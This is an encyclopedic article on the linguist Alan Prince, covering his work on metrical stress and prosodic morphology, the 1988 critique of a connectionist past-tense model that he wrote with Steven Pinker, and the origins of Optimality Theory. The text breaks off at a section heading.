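# Alan Prince: linguist and co-founder of Optimality Theory

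## Training, the theory of stress, and prosodic morphology, 1966 to 1990

Alan Prince (born 1946) is an American linguist who studies phonology, which covers how a language organises its sounds and the mental knowledge behind that organisation. His best-known work is Optimality Theory, a theory of grammar that he and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993. By then he had helped change how linguists describe stress and words formed by copying.

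Prince earned his bachelor's degree at McGill University in Montreal and, in 1975, his doctorate at MIT. He taught at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and then at Brandeis University, where he worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker. *Linguistics scholar credited with game-changing theory*, Rutgers University's announcement of his named chair, dates his arrival there to 1992. The earliest publications listed on his Rutgers faculty page, *Alan Prince*, are a 1967 chemistry paper on carbamates and a 1968 interview with the novelist John Barth. The first linguistic work listed is *Applying Stress*, from 1976, which Prince describes there as the metrical theory of word stress "in ovo" (in the egg).

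### Generative phonology after 1968

Prince trained in the department where Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle had written *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), the central work of early generative phonology. A generative grammar is an explicit system that derives the possible forms of a language, and linguists offer it as a description of what a speaker knows. In Chomsky and Halle's version, the speaker stores each word in an underlying form. Rewrite rules of the type "A becomes B next to C" apply to that form in a fixed order, and the last rule yields the surface form, which the speaker pronounces.

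In English *atom*, for example, the first vowel is the full vowel of "cat" and the second is schwa, the "uh" sound at the start of "about". In *atomic*, the first vowel is schwa and the second is full. A grammar of this kind stores one form with two full vowels. One rule stresses the first syllable of *atom* and the second of *atomic*, and a later rule turns unstressed vowels into schwa. The rules must apply in this order because no vowel counts as stressed or unstressed until the first rule has applied.

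These rules worked on a row of consonants and vowels, which had marks for the edges of words and their parts but no syllables. Much of the phonology of the next two decades consisted of grouping these sounds into larger units, and Prince had a large part in that. Sounds form syllables, syllables form feet (rhythmic units, typically of two syllables), and feet form words. This layered grouping is called prosody. Syllables also differ in weight. A syllable with a long vowel or a closing consonant usually counts as heavy, and one that ends in a short vowel as light. *Prosodic Morphology and Templatic Morphology* defines the unit of weight as the mora. A light syllable has one mora and a heavy syllable has two.

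### Stress as a relation

Chomsky and Halle treated stress as a property of individual vowels and wrote it as a number, with 1 for the main stress. When words combined into a phrase, one word kept its 1 and the other stresses weakened by one step. Steriade (2026) gives an example in *Introduction to Phonology*, a lecture course at MIT. *A mistake*, said alone, has the pattern 0-0-1. In *a mistake in the plan*, the main stress falls on *plan* and the pattern becomes 0-0-2-0-0-1. In the longer sentence *a mistake in the plan left a gap in the span*, the stress of *mistake* weakens to 4.

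This notation was odd because stress could take any number of values, while other phonological properties had only two (a consonant is voiced or it is not), and because the numbers were purely relative. A 2 meant only that the stress was weaker than a 1 somewhere nearby.

Mark Liberman, a fellow student at MIT, used a different notation in *The Intonational System of English* (1975), his doctoral thesis on how speakers fit a tune to a text. Liberman and Prince turned it into a general theory in *On Stress and Linguistic Rhythm* (1977). They drew each word or phrase as a tree that branches in two, and at every branching they labelled one side strong and the other weak. A strong unit is stronger than the unit on the other side of the same branching, but not necessarily loud in absolute terms. When a phrase becomes part of a larger one, the tree gains a branching at the top and nothing needs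 renumbering. The relations within the original phrase stay the same, which is largely what English speakers hear. Students of poetry found a use for the trees immediately. According to *The Rhythmic Structure of English Verse*, the rules that decide which lines are metrical become radically simpler when trees replace the numbers.

A tree that shows only relative strength misses some differences in stress, though. *Contest* and *tempest* are both strong-weak, but the second syllable of *contest* has some stress and a full vowel, while that of *tempest* has neither. Liberman and Prince therefore kept a plus-or-minus stress feature on the vowel, as Kager (1995) notes. Later versions of the theory replaced the feature with feet, giving *contest* two and *tempest* one.

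They supplemented the tree with a metrical grid, which represents rhythm as columns of marks over the syllables. The grid matters because of a well-known stress shift in English. *Thirteen* by itself has its main stress at the end, but in *thirteen men* most speakers move the stress to the first syllable and say *THIRteen MEN*. Older descriptions attributed this to the avoidance of clashing stresses, without saying exactly what a clash is.

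Hayes (1984), in *The Phonology of Rhythm in English*, sets out Liberman and Prince's procedure as explicit rules, and they apply to *thirteen men* as follows. In the tree, *thir* is weak and *teen* strong; one level up, *thirteen* is weak and *men* strong. Every syllable gets a mark on the bottom row of the grid. The strongest syllable of each word gets a second mark, so *teen* and *men* now have two. Finally, wherever the tree has a strong unit beside a weak one, the strongest syllable of the strong unit must have the taller column. *Men* has to rise above *teen*, and it gets a third mark. That is the grid on the left:

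```
                x                           x
        x       x           x               x
x       x       x           x       x       x
thir    teen    men         thir    teen    men
```

A clash is a pair of marks that are neighbours on their row and have no mark between them on the row just below. On the second row, the marks over *teen* and *men* clash. The Rhythm Rule repairs this by swapping the labels inside *thirteen* on the tree, so that *thir* becomes strong and *teen* weak. The grid on the right is built from the new tree. Its second-row marks stand over *thir* and *men*, with the bottom-row mark of *teen* between them, so they no longer clash. The rule does not apply if the syllable it would weaken is the strongest in its phrase, which is why *thirteen* normally stays as it is at the end of *I counted thirteen*.

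The definition is also useful in less obvious cases. Speakers readily shift the stress of *Cornell* in *Cornell hockey* but mostly don't in *Cornell athletics*. The trees don't explain the difference, since the relevant labels are the same in both phrases. The grids show that the unstressed first syllable of *athletics* separates the two stresses, so there is no clash to repair.

Hayes, who built on this work, found that clash in this sense still leads to wrong predictions fairly often. *Mississippi Mabel* and *Minneapolis Mike* both contain a clash, but speakers readily shift the stress in the first and resist shifting it in the second. Hayes explained the difference by proposing that stresses in English are ideally about four syllables apart. The shift in *Mississippi Mabel* widens the interval from two syllables to four, while the shift in *Minneapolis Mike* widens it from three to five,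 which is no closer to four. Both accounts handle *thirteen men* correctly. Hayes kept the grid and the idea that stress shifts serve rhythm, but gave up the definition of clash that had made the 1977 proposal so precise.

### Trees or grids

If the stress pattern of a phrase can be read from either the tree or the grid, one of the two representations looks redundant. Paul Kiparsky proposed in 1979 to keep only the trees. Prince argued for keeping only the grid in *Relating to the Grid* (1983), and Elisabeth Selkirk developed a grid-only theory at about the same time.

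In Prince's version, the rules build the grid directly. One of them, the End Rule, strengthens the element at one edge of a stretch of speech. In *thirteen men*, it would add the top mark to *men* because *men* is the last stressed word of the phrase, without needing a tree. The Rhythm Rule can then move a single mark along its row, from *teen* back to *thir*. For languages in which stress simply alternates through the word, Prince used what he called the Perfect Grid, which has no clashes or lapses (a lapse is a stretch where an expected beat is missing).

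Hyde (2009) uses the Perfect Grid as a reference point for classifying the alternating stress patterns of the world's languages, and counts four that conform to it. A five-syllable word can alternate perfectly with stress on the first, third and fifth syllables, or on the second and fourth. A six-syllable word can have stress on the odd syllables or on the even ones. Each language has one pattern for words of odd length and one for words of even length, which gives four combinations. The same four result from placing beats from the left or from the right, starting with a strong beat or a weak one, and neither description requires a tree.

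The main reply in defense of trees was Hayes's 1984 article, which thanks Prince for comments. Hayes denied that trees and grids are redundant, arguing that trees represent stress, which belongs to language, while grids represent rhythm, which language shares with music and verse. He looked for evidence of this difference in phrases with the same beats but different trees.

One such pair is *Peter's three red shirts* and *overdone steak blues* (a blues about overdone steak). Each has five syllables, with a strong beat on the first and the strongest on the last. In the first phrase, speakers can put an extra beat on *three*, making it stronger than *red* and dividing the phrase evenly. An extra beat on *done* would divide the second phrase just as evenly, but English speakers reject it, and *done* and *steak* remain level. The phrases are grouped differently, with *three* as the left-hand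 part of *three red shirts* and *done* as the right-hand part of *overdone*. Hayes generalised this into a constraint that an extra beat may not go to a syllable that heads a right-hand branch.

Hayes then derived the constraint from the broader principle that a rule operating on trees must take the largest constituents it can, and argued that the same principle applies to rules that move phrases within a sentence. The judgments are subtle, and Hayes admitted that some of the phrases are ones only linguists say. But he reported that people who claim to hear no difference in stress still tap differently on a table, with three taps for *almost hard-boiled egg*, which patterns with *Peter's three red shirts*, and four for *overdone steak blues*.

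Hayes also gave a counterexample to Prince's claim that stress does not shift inside a word when that word is part of a larger shifting phrase. By Hayes's account, in *a hundred thirteen men* the stress of the whole number moves forward to *hundred*, and stress also shifts inside *thirteen*.

Hayes concedes that a grid theorist could restate the constraint on right-hand branches, but objects that the restatement would be brute force. His objection seems fair, but limited. The evidence shows that stress rules depend on which syllables belong together, which a bare grid cannot record, but it does not show that this information has to be represented in a tree. Linguists later added brackets to the grid, and Kiparsky, in a survey of metre, treats trees and bracketed grids as convertible into each other. Steriade's course still follows Liberman and Prince in introducing stress as a form of rhythm,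 using both strong-weak trees and grids.

### Templates made of syllables and feet

The shapes of words soon gave Prince himself a reason to want groups. Some languages form words by reduplication, the copying of all or part of a word, for instance to make a plural. Others fit the consonants of a root into a fixed pattern. The Arabic root *k-t-b*, which has to do with writing, gives *kattab*, "make someone write", on the pattern CVCCVC, where C is a consonant and V a vowel. In both types the shape, or template, is constant and its content comes from elsewhere. McCarthy had proposed in 1981 that such templates are strings of C and V slots, and Alec Marantz extended the idea to reduplication in 1982.

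McCarthy and Prince then set out to replace the slots. They first presented the new theory in March 1985, and the manuscript circulated from October 1986. Ten years later they issued it as a technical report, *Prosodic Morphology 1986* (McCarthy and Prince 1996), with corrections set between the original paragraphs. They argued that templates consist only of prosodic units (the word, the foot, and the syllable, light or heavy).

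McCarthy and Prince begin by arguing that grammatical processes can depend on counting moras, syllables or feet, but seldom beyond two. English adds *-er* to adjectives that amount to a single foot, hence *redder* and *stupider* but not *obtuser*. Estonian drops the final vowel of certain nouns, so underlying *tänava*, "street", surfaces as *tänav*. It keeps the vowel in *kana*, "chicken", because a noun must have two moras and *kan* would have only one, as a final consonant adds no weight there. Prince had worked this case out in 1980. McCarthy and Prince know of no process that depends on the raw number of sounds, yet a slot template for the Arabic verb requires counting to seven. Three bare slots are about the simplest template that a slot theory allows, but they would define a prefix that McCarthy and Prince call impossible, one that copies any three sounds and turns *badupi* into *bad-badupi*,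 *bladupi* into *bla-bladupi* and *adupi* into *adu-adupi*.

Ilokano, a language of the northern Philippines, supplies their first full example. It forms the progressive ("be reading", "be working") with *ag-* and a copied piece of the verb:

| Verb | Progressive | Shape of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| *adal*, "study" | *ag-ad-adal* | VC |
| *basa*, "read" | *ag-bas-basa* | CVC |
| *takder*, "stand" | *ag-tak-takder* | CVC |
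| *trabaho*, "work" | *ag-trab-trabaho* | CCVC |

No single string of consonant and vowel slots matches all four copies. A slot theory has to assume the longest string, CCVC, and discard any slots left unfilled. McCarthy and Prince object that no one had found convincing independent evidence for those empty slots. In their analysis, the copies all have the same shape because each is a syllable as large as Ilokano allows.

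The noun plurals behave in the same way. Hayes and Abad (1989), in *Reduplication and Syllabification in Ilokano*, record *kal-kaldiŋ*, "goats", and *pus-pusa*, "cats" (*ŋ* is the sound at the end of "sing"). *Kal* is the first syllable of *kaldiŋ*, but *pus* is not a syllable of *pusa*, which divides into *pu* and *sa* because a consonant between two vowels belongs to the second vowel's syllable. The plural therefore can't be formed simply by copying the noun's first syllable.

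McCarthy and Prince's procedure avoids the difficulty. The grammar first copies the string of sounds, *p-u-s-a*, without its division into syllables. It then places an empty syllable before the noun and fills it from the left with *p*, *u* and *s*. The *s* can close the syllable because no vowel follows it within the prefix. The final *a* would need a second syllable, so the grammar drops it. The result is *pus-pusa*.

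The verb *dait*, "sew", which has two vowels in a row, shows a limit on how the template is filled. It divides into *da* and *it*, and the 1986 text gives *ag-da-dait*. The *i* does not fit into the same syllable as *a*, and copying cannot skip it to reach the *t*, which would yield *dat*. Hayes and Abad showed that the 1986 form was mistaken and that the copy is long, *daa-dait*, or in some dialects *dad-dait*. A plain syllable could stop at *da*, but a heavy syllable needs a second mora, which the language supplies by lengthening the vowel or doubling a consonant. McCarthy and Prince accepted the correction in 1996. It strengthens their case, because "heavy syllable" covers *pus*, *trab* and *daa*, while no single sequence of consonants and vowels covers all three. Hayes and Abad drew the same conclusion from their data. Lin (2015) prefers to start from a foot containing the two moras,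 which changes the unit but keeps the approach.

Other languages use other units. Tagalog, a relative of Ilokano, has the same verb *trabaho*, and "just finished working" is *ka-ta-trabaho*. Its template is the smallest ordinary syllable, at most one consonant and a vowel. Mokilese, spoken in Micronesia, requires a heavy syllable: *poki*, "beat", gives *pok-poki*. The verb *pa*, "weave", is too short to fill the template, so the copy has a long vowel, giving *paa-pa*. In Warlpiri, an Australian language, the copied part of a verb is a foot, either one syllable with a long vowel or two with short vowels. These two shapes count as equal for stress.

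That last case ties the theory of word formation to the theory of stress, and McCarthy and Prince revised the inventory of feet to serve both. They allowed two basic kinds. In a balanced foot, the two halves weigh the same and the first is normally strong. In an uneven foot, a light syllable precedes a heavy one, and the heavy one is strong. They took this asymmetry from an earlier survey by Hayes, who connected it with listeners' tendency to hear a series of even pulses as pairs that begin with the stronger beat. A language without heavy syllables should therefore not have a weak-strong rhythm. Some languages do stress the second half of balanced feet, and to account for them McCarthy and Prince added a uniformity requirement, which extends the pattern of the uneven feet to the balanced ones.

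The procedure for filling templates was less secure than the templates themselves. *Dait* shows that copying cannot skip a sound, but Tagalog *ta-trabaho* skips the *r*. McCarthy and Prince had to treat skipping as a peculiarity of the smallest syllable, and they postponed the technical details. They also withdrew some analyses. In Orokaiva, a language of Papua New Guinea, *uhuke*, "blow", becomes *uhuhuke*. In 1986 they divided this as *uh-uhuke*, with the copy at the front. By 1996 they thought it almost certain that the copy sits inside the word, as *u-hu-huke*. The first type of division would be correct for Oykangand, an Australian language in which *algal*, "straight", becomes *alg-algal*. McCarthy and Prince themselves pointed out that the 1986 theory did not rule it out for Orokaiva, and their later reanalysis of the pattern relied on Optimality Theory.

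## The critique of a neural network model with Steven Pinker, 1988

Prince's collaboration with Steven Pinker overlapped with the work on templates. In *Whatever happened to the past tense debate?*, a chapter in a volume of essays honouring Prince, Pinker recalls that the collaboration began when Prince sent him comments on a paper by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. The paper described a neural network that learned to form the English past tense. Prince had found flaws in the network and explained why linguists assumed things it lacked, such as stored words, grammatical categories and rules. Each of these explained something about the past tense, so this small part of English could be used to test how the mind handles language in general.

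Pinker and Prince published their critique as equal authors in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), which takes up more than a hundred pages of the journal *Cognition*.

### The 1986 model

Children sometimes say *breaked* or *hitted*, though adults don't. Researchers had long taken such errors as evidence that a child works out a rule, roughly "add *-ed*", and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland set out to produce the same errors without a rule. They built a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples.

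The input was the sound of a verb's basic form, or stem, and the output was the sound of its past tense. Each of the 460 input units was connected to each of the 460 output units, with no layer in between. A unit was either on or off. An output unit added up the signals from the active input units, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and tended to switch on if the total exceeded a threshold. During training, the program compared the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit was wrongly off, the program slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. If a unit was wrongly on, the program did the reverse.

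A network of this kind takes in an unordered set of properties, but the sounds of a word come in order. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each word into overlapping triples. *Strip* becomes #st, str, tri, rip and ip#, where # marks the edge of the word. Giving every possible triple its own unit would have required more than two billion connections, so they let each unit stand for a triple of phonetic features, for example a high vowel followed by two stops, as in *ipt*.

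Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on ten common verbs, ten times each, and then on 420 verbs (including the first ten), 190 times each. The network went through a phase of childlike errors such as *bringed*, but by the end it gave the right past tense for regular verbs like *look* and irregular ones like *sing*, and even for *go*. They concluded that one can explain how children acquire the past tense without assuming that a rule is "anything more than a description of the language".

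### The objections

Pinker and Prince admired the model's precision, which allowed them to check it in detail against English and against records of children's speech. They first criticized its use of triples to represent words. The code records which triples a word contains but not how many times each occurs, so some different words have the same code. Their example is the Oykangand pair from Prince's work on reduplication, which they spell *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both words contain only the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. No two verbs in the English training set had the same code, but a code that is identical for two different words of a real language can't be how people store words.

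The triples also obscure similarities between words. *Slit* and *silt* have no triples in common, although neighbouring sounds often change places in the history of a language, as when English *brid* became *bird*. Coding the sounds by their features helps only a little.

The code also makes unnatural rules easy to learn. No language marks a tense by reversing the word, which would turn *pit* into *tip*. In the network, reversal only requires a connection from each triple ABC to its mirror image CBA. Since all connections start at zero, learning this takes exactly as much adjustment as learning to leave a word unchanged. The network therefore does not explain why the regular past tense leaves the stem unchanged instead of reversing it.

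Pinker and Prince also drew an argument from phonology, Prince's own field. The regular past tense ending has three pronunciations: *t* in *walked*, *d* in *jogged*, and a vowel plus *d* in *patted*. The same three appear in adjectives made from nouns, such as *hooked*, *long-nosed* and *one-handed*, and the plural ending varies in a parallel way in *hawks*, *dogs* and *hoses*. On a rule-based account, speakers store one past tense ending, *d*, and two general rules of English pronunciation produce the other two forms. One rule inserts a vowel between consonants that are too similar, and the other makes the *d* voiceless after a voiceless consonant. A network that goes straight from stem to past tense learns the pattern for the past tense only. Pinker and Prince estimated that English speakers who learned this way would have to learn the pattern about eleven separate times, and nothing would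 ensure that they learned the same pattern each time.

Homophones cause a different problem. A network that receives only the sounds of verbs must give two verbs that sound alike the same past tense, but the past of *ring* is *rang* and the past of *wring* is *wrung*. Verbs made from nouns are regular even when they sound like irregular verbs. An army *ringed* the city, and a baseball player whose fly ball is caught has *flied out*, not *flown out*. Pinker and Prince explain that irregularity belongs to verb roots. The baseball verb comes from the noun *fly ball*, and since a noun has no past tense, the verb is regular.

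Pinker and Prince argued that adding units for meaning would not help much, because a verb's meaning doesn't determine its past tense. *Hit*, *strike* and *slap* are close in meaning but form their past tenses in three different ways. *Stand* and *understand* form theirs the same way, though they differ in meaning. *Ring* and *wring* have different past tenses because they are different words, and the network had no way to represent a word apart from its features.

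Rumelhart and McClelland had also published the network's responses to 72 regular verbs from outside the training set. It went wrong on 24 of them. For six of these, including *jump* and *soak*, no form was strong enough to count as an answer. *Squat* became *squakt*, *mail* became *membled* and *tour* became *toureder*, while seven verbs tended to take the ending twice, as in *typeded*. Pinker and Prince classed 20 of the 72 responses, or 28 percent, as seriously wrong. They blamed the network's lack of a variable like "stem" in the rule "add *-ed* to the stem", which applies to a verb whatever its sounds. The network had learned only links between particular sound features and particular endings. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children don't apply rules perfectly either. Pinker and Prince answered that no adult is ever at a loss for the past tense of *soak*, and that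 a theory has to explain how children become adults.

The network's main attraction, however, was its resemblance to children. A child often uses *went* or *brought* correctly, later starts to say *goed* or *bringed*, and eventually recovers, so accuracy over time follows a U-shaped curve. The network's accuracy began to dip exactly when its training set grew from ten verbs to 420. Eight of the first ten were irregular, but four-fifths of the full set were regular, and this sudden majority strengthened the *-ed* connections until they overrode the irregular forms. Rumelhart and McClelland defended the schedule by arguing that children learn the most common verbs first, many of them irregular, and then rapidly acquire a larger vocabulary.

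Pinker and Prince checked this against speech samples from three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. On average, regular verbs made up between 44 and 54 percent of the children's verbs at every stage, with no consistent rise before the errors began. A jump from 20 to 80 percent would be hard to miss, even with only three children. Plurals show the same dip, although nearly all common nouns are regular from the start. Adam said *feet* nine times in the samples before he first said *foots*, at three years and nine months. Pinker and Prince thought it most likely that the errors start when a child realises that two memorised forms are the present and past of one verb, and can begin to look for a pattern, though they had less evidence for this explanation than against the network's.

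Prince and Pinker also disputed the source of errors like *ated*. The network produces such forms by blending *ate* with *eated*. They argued that children mistake *ate* for a stem, since children also say *wenting*, which no blend of past tenses could produce. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist S. A. Kuczaj, these errors almost disappeared when the children were given the correct stem.

Some of the network's successes had simpler explanations. Children make more errors on some kinds of irregular verb than on others. Early in the second phase of training, the network's ranking of six kinds had a correlation of 0.77 with the children's, but this fell to 0.31 and then 0.14 as training went on. Pinker and Prince got a correlation of 0.71 just by counting how many irregular verbs in the training set showed each vowel change, which a learner that forms rules could also do.

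In Pinker and Prince's own account, a rule produces regular past tenses and memory supplies irregular ones. Because memory works partly by resemblance, irregular verbs survive in families such as *blow*, *grow*, *know* and *throw*, though membership is unpredictable (*glow* and *flow* are regular). When memory supplies a form, that form blocks the rule. Pinker and Prince accepted that a network might be a good model of the memory part.

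### One network and networks in general

Several of these faults are specific to the 1986 model, and another network could avoid them with a better code for sounds and a more realistic training set. Pinker and Prince traced other faults to the design, which represents a word only as a bundle of features and goes from input to output in a single step. They expected similar problems wherever researchers used such networks for language or reasoning.

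Connectionists could reply that networks with intermediate layers, which already existed, would do better. Pinker and Prince answered that a model nobody had built could not support Rumelhart and McClelland's conclusions. They added that a successful one might simply implement the rules. If its designers give it separate parts for stems, endings and pronunciation because linguistic theory calls for them, then the theory still provides the explanation and the network only implements it. Rules would become dispensable only if a network organised itself without such help, which Pinker and Prince saw no reason to expect but did not rule out. They also criticised connectionists, including Paul Smolensky, for treating rules as mere approximations. Prince and Smolensky soon used ideas from neural networks to develop Optimality Theory together.

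### The exchange with Stevan Harnad

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, then at Princeton, thought the scope of the argument was still unclear. On 24 August 1988 he posted a challenge, *Pinker & Prince on Rules & Learning*, to two online discussion groups. Harnad called himself a sceptic about connectionism's achievements so far, but he objected that one network's failure cannot show that networks fail in principle. He also said the regular past tense looked like the sort of pattern a statistical learner should find, and asked whether Pinker and Prince believed that networks could not learn it.

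Harnad posted their two answers, a brief *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* and a longer open letter, on 1 September. They denied making any claim about what networks can do in principle, and wrote that "there may be some nets that can learn it". They were asking how people learn it. Networks that link sound features to sound features are good at exploiting resemblances among words. This suits irregular verbs, but such a network is "simply the wrong tool for the job" of learning the regular rule, which ignores resemblance.

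In the letter, Prince and Pinker cited as new evidence a network that Egedi and Sproat had just built. It also linked sounds to sounds, but it had an extra layer, a different learning method, a different sound code and a different way of reading out words. Its successes and failures were virtually the same as those of the original model.

Harnad's rejoinder appeared four minutes after the letter. He wrote that two unsuccessful networks were not many tries and that he still found the paper ambiguous. Pinker and Prince had said that a network merely implements a rule if its designers wire it to do what the rule does. Harnad's main point concerned a network that learns the rule from examples. Such a network would have learned what symbolic theories typically build in, and he thought this might be one of the most important differences between the two approaches.

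The exchange settled what Pinker and Prince were claiming but left Harnad's last question open, because their criterion fits a network wired by hand much better than one that learns a rule through training.

### The debate since 1988

Connectionists later replaced many of the parts of the model that Pinker and Prince had criticised. Pater's *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60* (2018) describes networks that mark the position of each sound in a word, others that process a word one sound at a time, and a model by Touretzky and Wheeler that cannot represent reversals.

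Connectionists also defended a single system for all verbs. McClelland and Patterson (2002), for example, argued that children's use of the regular ending seems to increase gradually, as one would expect if connections slowly gain strength. Pater takes this as a reason to give rules a probability of applying, and notes that Pinker and Prince had already sketched a learner whose candidate rules gain strength and compete. He adds that a two-part theory might also explain the gradual increase without such rules, if children retrieve irregular forms from memory only some of the time.

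Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe the past tense as "quasiregular", with irregular verbs departing from the main pattern to different degrees. *Kept* still ends in *t*, like *stepped*, while *went* does not resemble *go* at all. This is awkward for a theory that sharply separates rules from memory, although Pinker and Prince could answer that memorised forms may resemble regular ones for historical reasons.

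Pater sees no single winner in the debate. In his view, the networks showed how much a simple, explicit learning procedure can achieve using the sound features linguists use, while the critics identified a great deal of structure in language that the early networks missed. He also points out that the two-part theory is probably not the standard view among generative linguists. Chomsky and Halle had written rules for irregular vowel changes too, and Albright and Hayes later proposed a single system made entirely of rules. A linguist can therefore accept mental rules but reject Pinker and Prince's division of labour.

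In *No integration without structured representations*, Berent and Marcus replied that Pater had understated a real disagreement. They hold that a learner has a rule only if it extends the pattern to every possible word, however unfamiliar. For example, an English speaker can add *-ed* even to an invented verb that begins with the last sound of *Bach* and ends in *-ake*. They argue that networks that learn only associations between examples fail such tests, and that any merger of the two traditions must include categories and variables. Pinker and Prince had raised the same objection about variables in 1988, and Berent and Marcus restated it as a test that researchers can run on any network.

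Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned most directly to the 1988 paper in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. They used an encoder-decoder network, in which one part reads the verb in sequence and another produces the past tense. It had no built-in knowledge of phonology, yet it handled regular and irregular verbs in the training set and generalised to real verbs it had not seen. During training, its accuracy on irregular verbs rose and fell, as children's does on a small scale. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that newer networks escape many, but not all, of Pinker and Prince's objections. A response, *Are we there yet?* (2019), agreed that the newer networks had overcome many of the old problems, but found too little evidence to call them good models of how people process word forms.

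Neural networks can clearly learn the English past tense, since today's language models are neural networks and write fluent English. Pinker and Prince told Harnad that their real question was whether people learn it in the same way, which is harder to answer. Language models train on far more words than any child hears. And a network that scores well on real verbs has learned English, but it may not hesitate and make mistakes where people do.

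## Optimality Theory with Paul Smolensky, from 1990

Pater points out that Prince and Smolensky had taken opposite sides in the debate over neural networks before they began to work together. Smolensky brought to the partnership an idea about what a network computes. It came from harmony theory, whose foundations he had laid in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (1986). In that theory, "harmony" is a number that measures how well a network's activity fits its connections.

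In *Optimality*, a 1997 article in *Science*, Prince and Smolensky illustrate harmony with two units joined by a connection of strength −2. The harmony of the pair is the product of the two activities and the connection strength. If both units have activity +1, harmony is −2. If one has +1 and the other −1, harmony is +2. The connection therefore works as a constraint against having both units on at once, and a more negative strength would make the constraint more important. In certain networks, activity spreads from a fixed input until the whole network reaches the pattern with the highest total harmony. With many connections, that pattern usually violates some constraints to satisfy others.

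In 1990 Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Smolensky applied the idea to language under the name Harmonic Grammar. *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* credits George Lakoff and John Goldsmith with first linking harmony to linguistics. In a Harmonic Grammar each constraint has a numerical weight, and the grammatical form is the one with the smallest total penalty.

Pater's example is an invented word, *batan*, whose second syllable is heavy. One constraint, with a weight of 5, requires stress on heavy syllables. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids stress on the last syllable. *Batán* has a penalty of 2 and *bátan* a penalty of 5, so *batán* wins. *Bata* has no heavy syllable, so *báta* has no penalty and wins. The ban on final stress is violated in the first word but determines the stress in the second. This would not be possible if a language could only switch the ban on or off.

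In 1990, when Prince was at Brandeis and Smolensky at the University of Colorado, they applied to the National Science Foundation for a small grant, which paid for their long-distance collaboration. They first presented their theory in Arizona in April 1991. That summer they taught it at the Linguistic Society of America's institute in Santa Cruz, which UCSC's *Alan Prince Visits* calls the site of its first serious launch. *Optimality Theory* (Prince and Smolensky 1993) set it out in full. They circulated the manuscript in April 1993, their universities issued it as a technical report in July, and it came out as a book in 2004.

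### From rules to constraints

The 1993 manuscript opens with a difficulty in rules of the type "A becomes B next to C". Phonologists kept finding that the important regularities lay in the outputs of rules. A language might have one rule that deletes a consonant and another that inserts a vowel, both of which prevent words from ending in two consonants. The rules describe two unrelated changes, so their common result looks like a coincidence. Many phonologists had therefore supplemented their rules with constraints on outputs, but they had not agreed on how the constraints affected the rules or one another. Prince and Smolensky called this "a kind of conceptual crisis".

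Prince and Smolensky removed the rules and let the constraints conflict. A function called Gen (for "generator") takes an underlying form and produces a very large set of candidate pronunciations. The grammar then compares these candidates using two kinds of constraint. Markedness constraints penalise complex structures, such as a syllable that ends in a consonant. Faithfulness constraints penalise differences between the input and the output. Every candidate may violate some constraint, and the surface form is the candidate that best satisfies the constraints overall.

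In his 2007 chapter *The pursuit of theory*, Prince uses the ranking of constraints to define the best candidate. Candidate *a* is better than candidate *b* on a single constraint if *a* violates it fewer times. It is better on the whole ranking if it is better on the highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes the two. A candidate is optimal if no other candidate is better on the whole ranking.

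According to the theory, Gen and the constraints are the same in every language, so grammars differ only in how they rank the constraints. Prince and Smolensky's simplest illustration comes from syntax. English speakers say *it rains*, with an *it* that means nothing, because the constraint requiring sentences to have subjects outranks the constraint against meaningless words. Italian has the opposite ranking, so Italian speakers say *piove*, "rains".

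### A worked example

Three constraints from the 1993 manuscript are enough to show how a ranking produces a language. No-Coda penalises a consonant at the end of a syllable. Parse penalises an input sound that the speaker does not pronounce, and Fill penalises an added sound. (The manuscript defines the last two through unused sounds and empty positions in syllables. McCarthy and Prince soon replaced this device with their Correspondence Theory.)

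Suppose the input is *kat*. The faithful candidate *kat* violates No-Coda, *ka* violates Parse, and *kata* violates Fill. The table shows the ranking No-Coda, then Fill, then Parse. An asterisk marks a violation, an exclamation mark shows where a candidate loses, and the arrow points to the winner.

| Input: *kat* | No-Coda | Fill | Parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kat* | \*! | | |
| → *ka* | | | \* |
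| *kata* | | \*! | |

No-Coda eliminates *kat*, because the other two candidates satisfy it. Fill then eliminates *kata*. Only *ka* remains, and its violation of Parse no longer matters.

Three constraints can be ranked in six ways, and in each ranking the winner is the candidate that violates the lowest constraint. Parse is lowest in two rankings, which give *ka*. Fill is lowest in two others, which give *kata*, and No-Coda is lowest in the last two, which give *kat*. The six rankings therefore yield three languages. One deletes final consonants, one adds a vowel after them, and one keeps them unchanged, as English does.

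Other candidates make no difference. Under every ranking, *katata* loses to *kata* because it violates Fill three times, and *a* loses to *ka* because it violates Parse twice. This is why Gen can safely produce an unlimited number of candidates.

If the input in this example is *ka*, the output *ka* violates none of the three constraints and wins under all six rankings. No ranking therefore produces a language in which every syllable must end in a consonant, and linguists know of no such language. The claim that every ranking is a possible language would be wrong if a ranking produced a language that never occurs, or if no ranking produced a language that does occur.

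The same constraints can replace a rule that applies only in a certain context. The French word for "small" has a final *t* in its underlying form, *petit*. Speakers drop it in *petit chien*, "little dog", but pronounce it in *petit oeuf*, "little egg". If No-Coda outranks Parse, the *t* is dropped when it would close a syllable. Before a vowel, it can begin the next syllable without violating No-Coda, so it is kept, as Parse requires. Prince and Smolensky admit that they have simplified the French facts. The feminine *petite*, for example, ends in a pronounced *t*.

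Prince and Smolensky based their main opening argument on Imdlawn Tashlhiyt, a Berber dialect of Morocco in which any sound can be the centre of a syllable, even *t* or *k*. François Dell and Mohamed Elmedlaoui had shown that speakers divide *txznt*, "you stored", into *tx* and *znt*, with *x* and *n* as the centres. They divide *txznakkw*, "she even stockpiled", into *txz* and *nakkw*, where *z* is a centre and *n* begins the syllable of the vowel *a*. A list of permitted centres could not describe this, since it would include every sound. The choice depends on which of the available sounds makes the best centre, which a theory that compares candidates can express directly.

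### Ranking and weights

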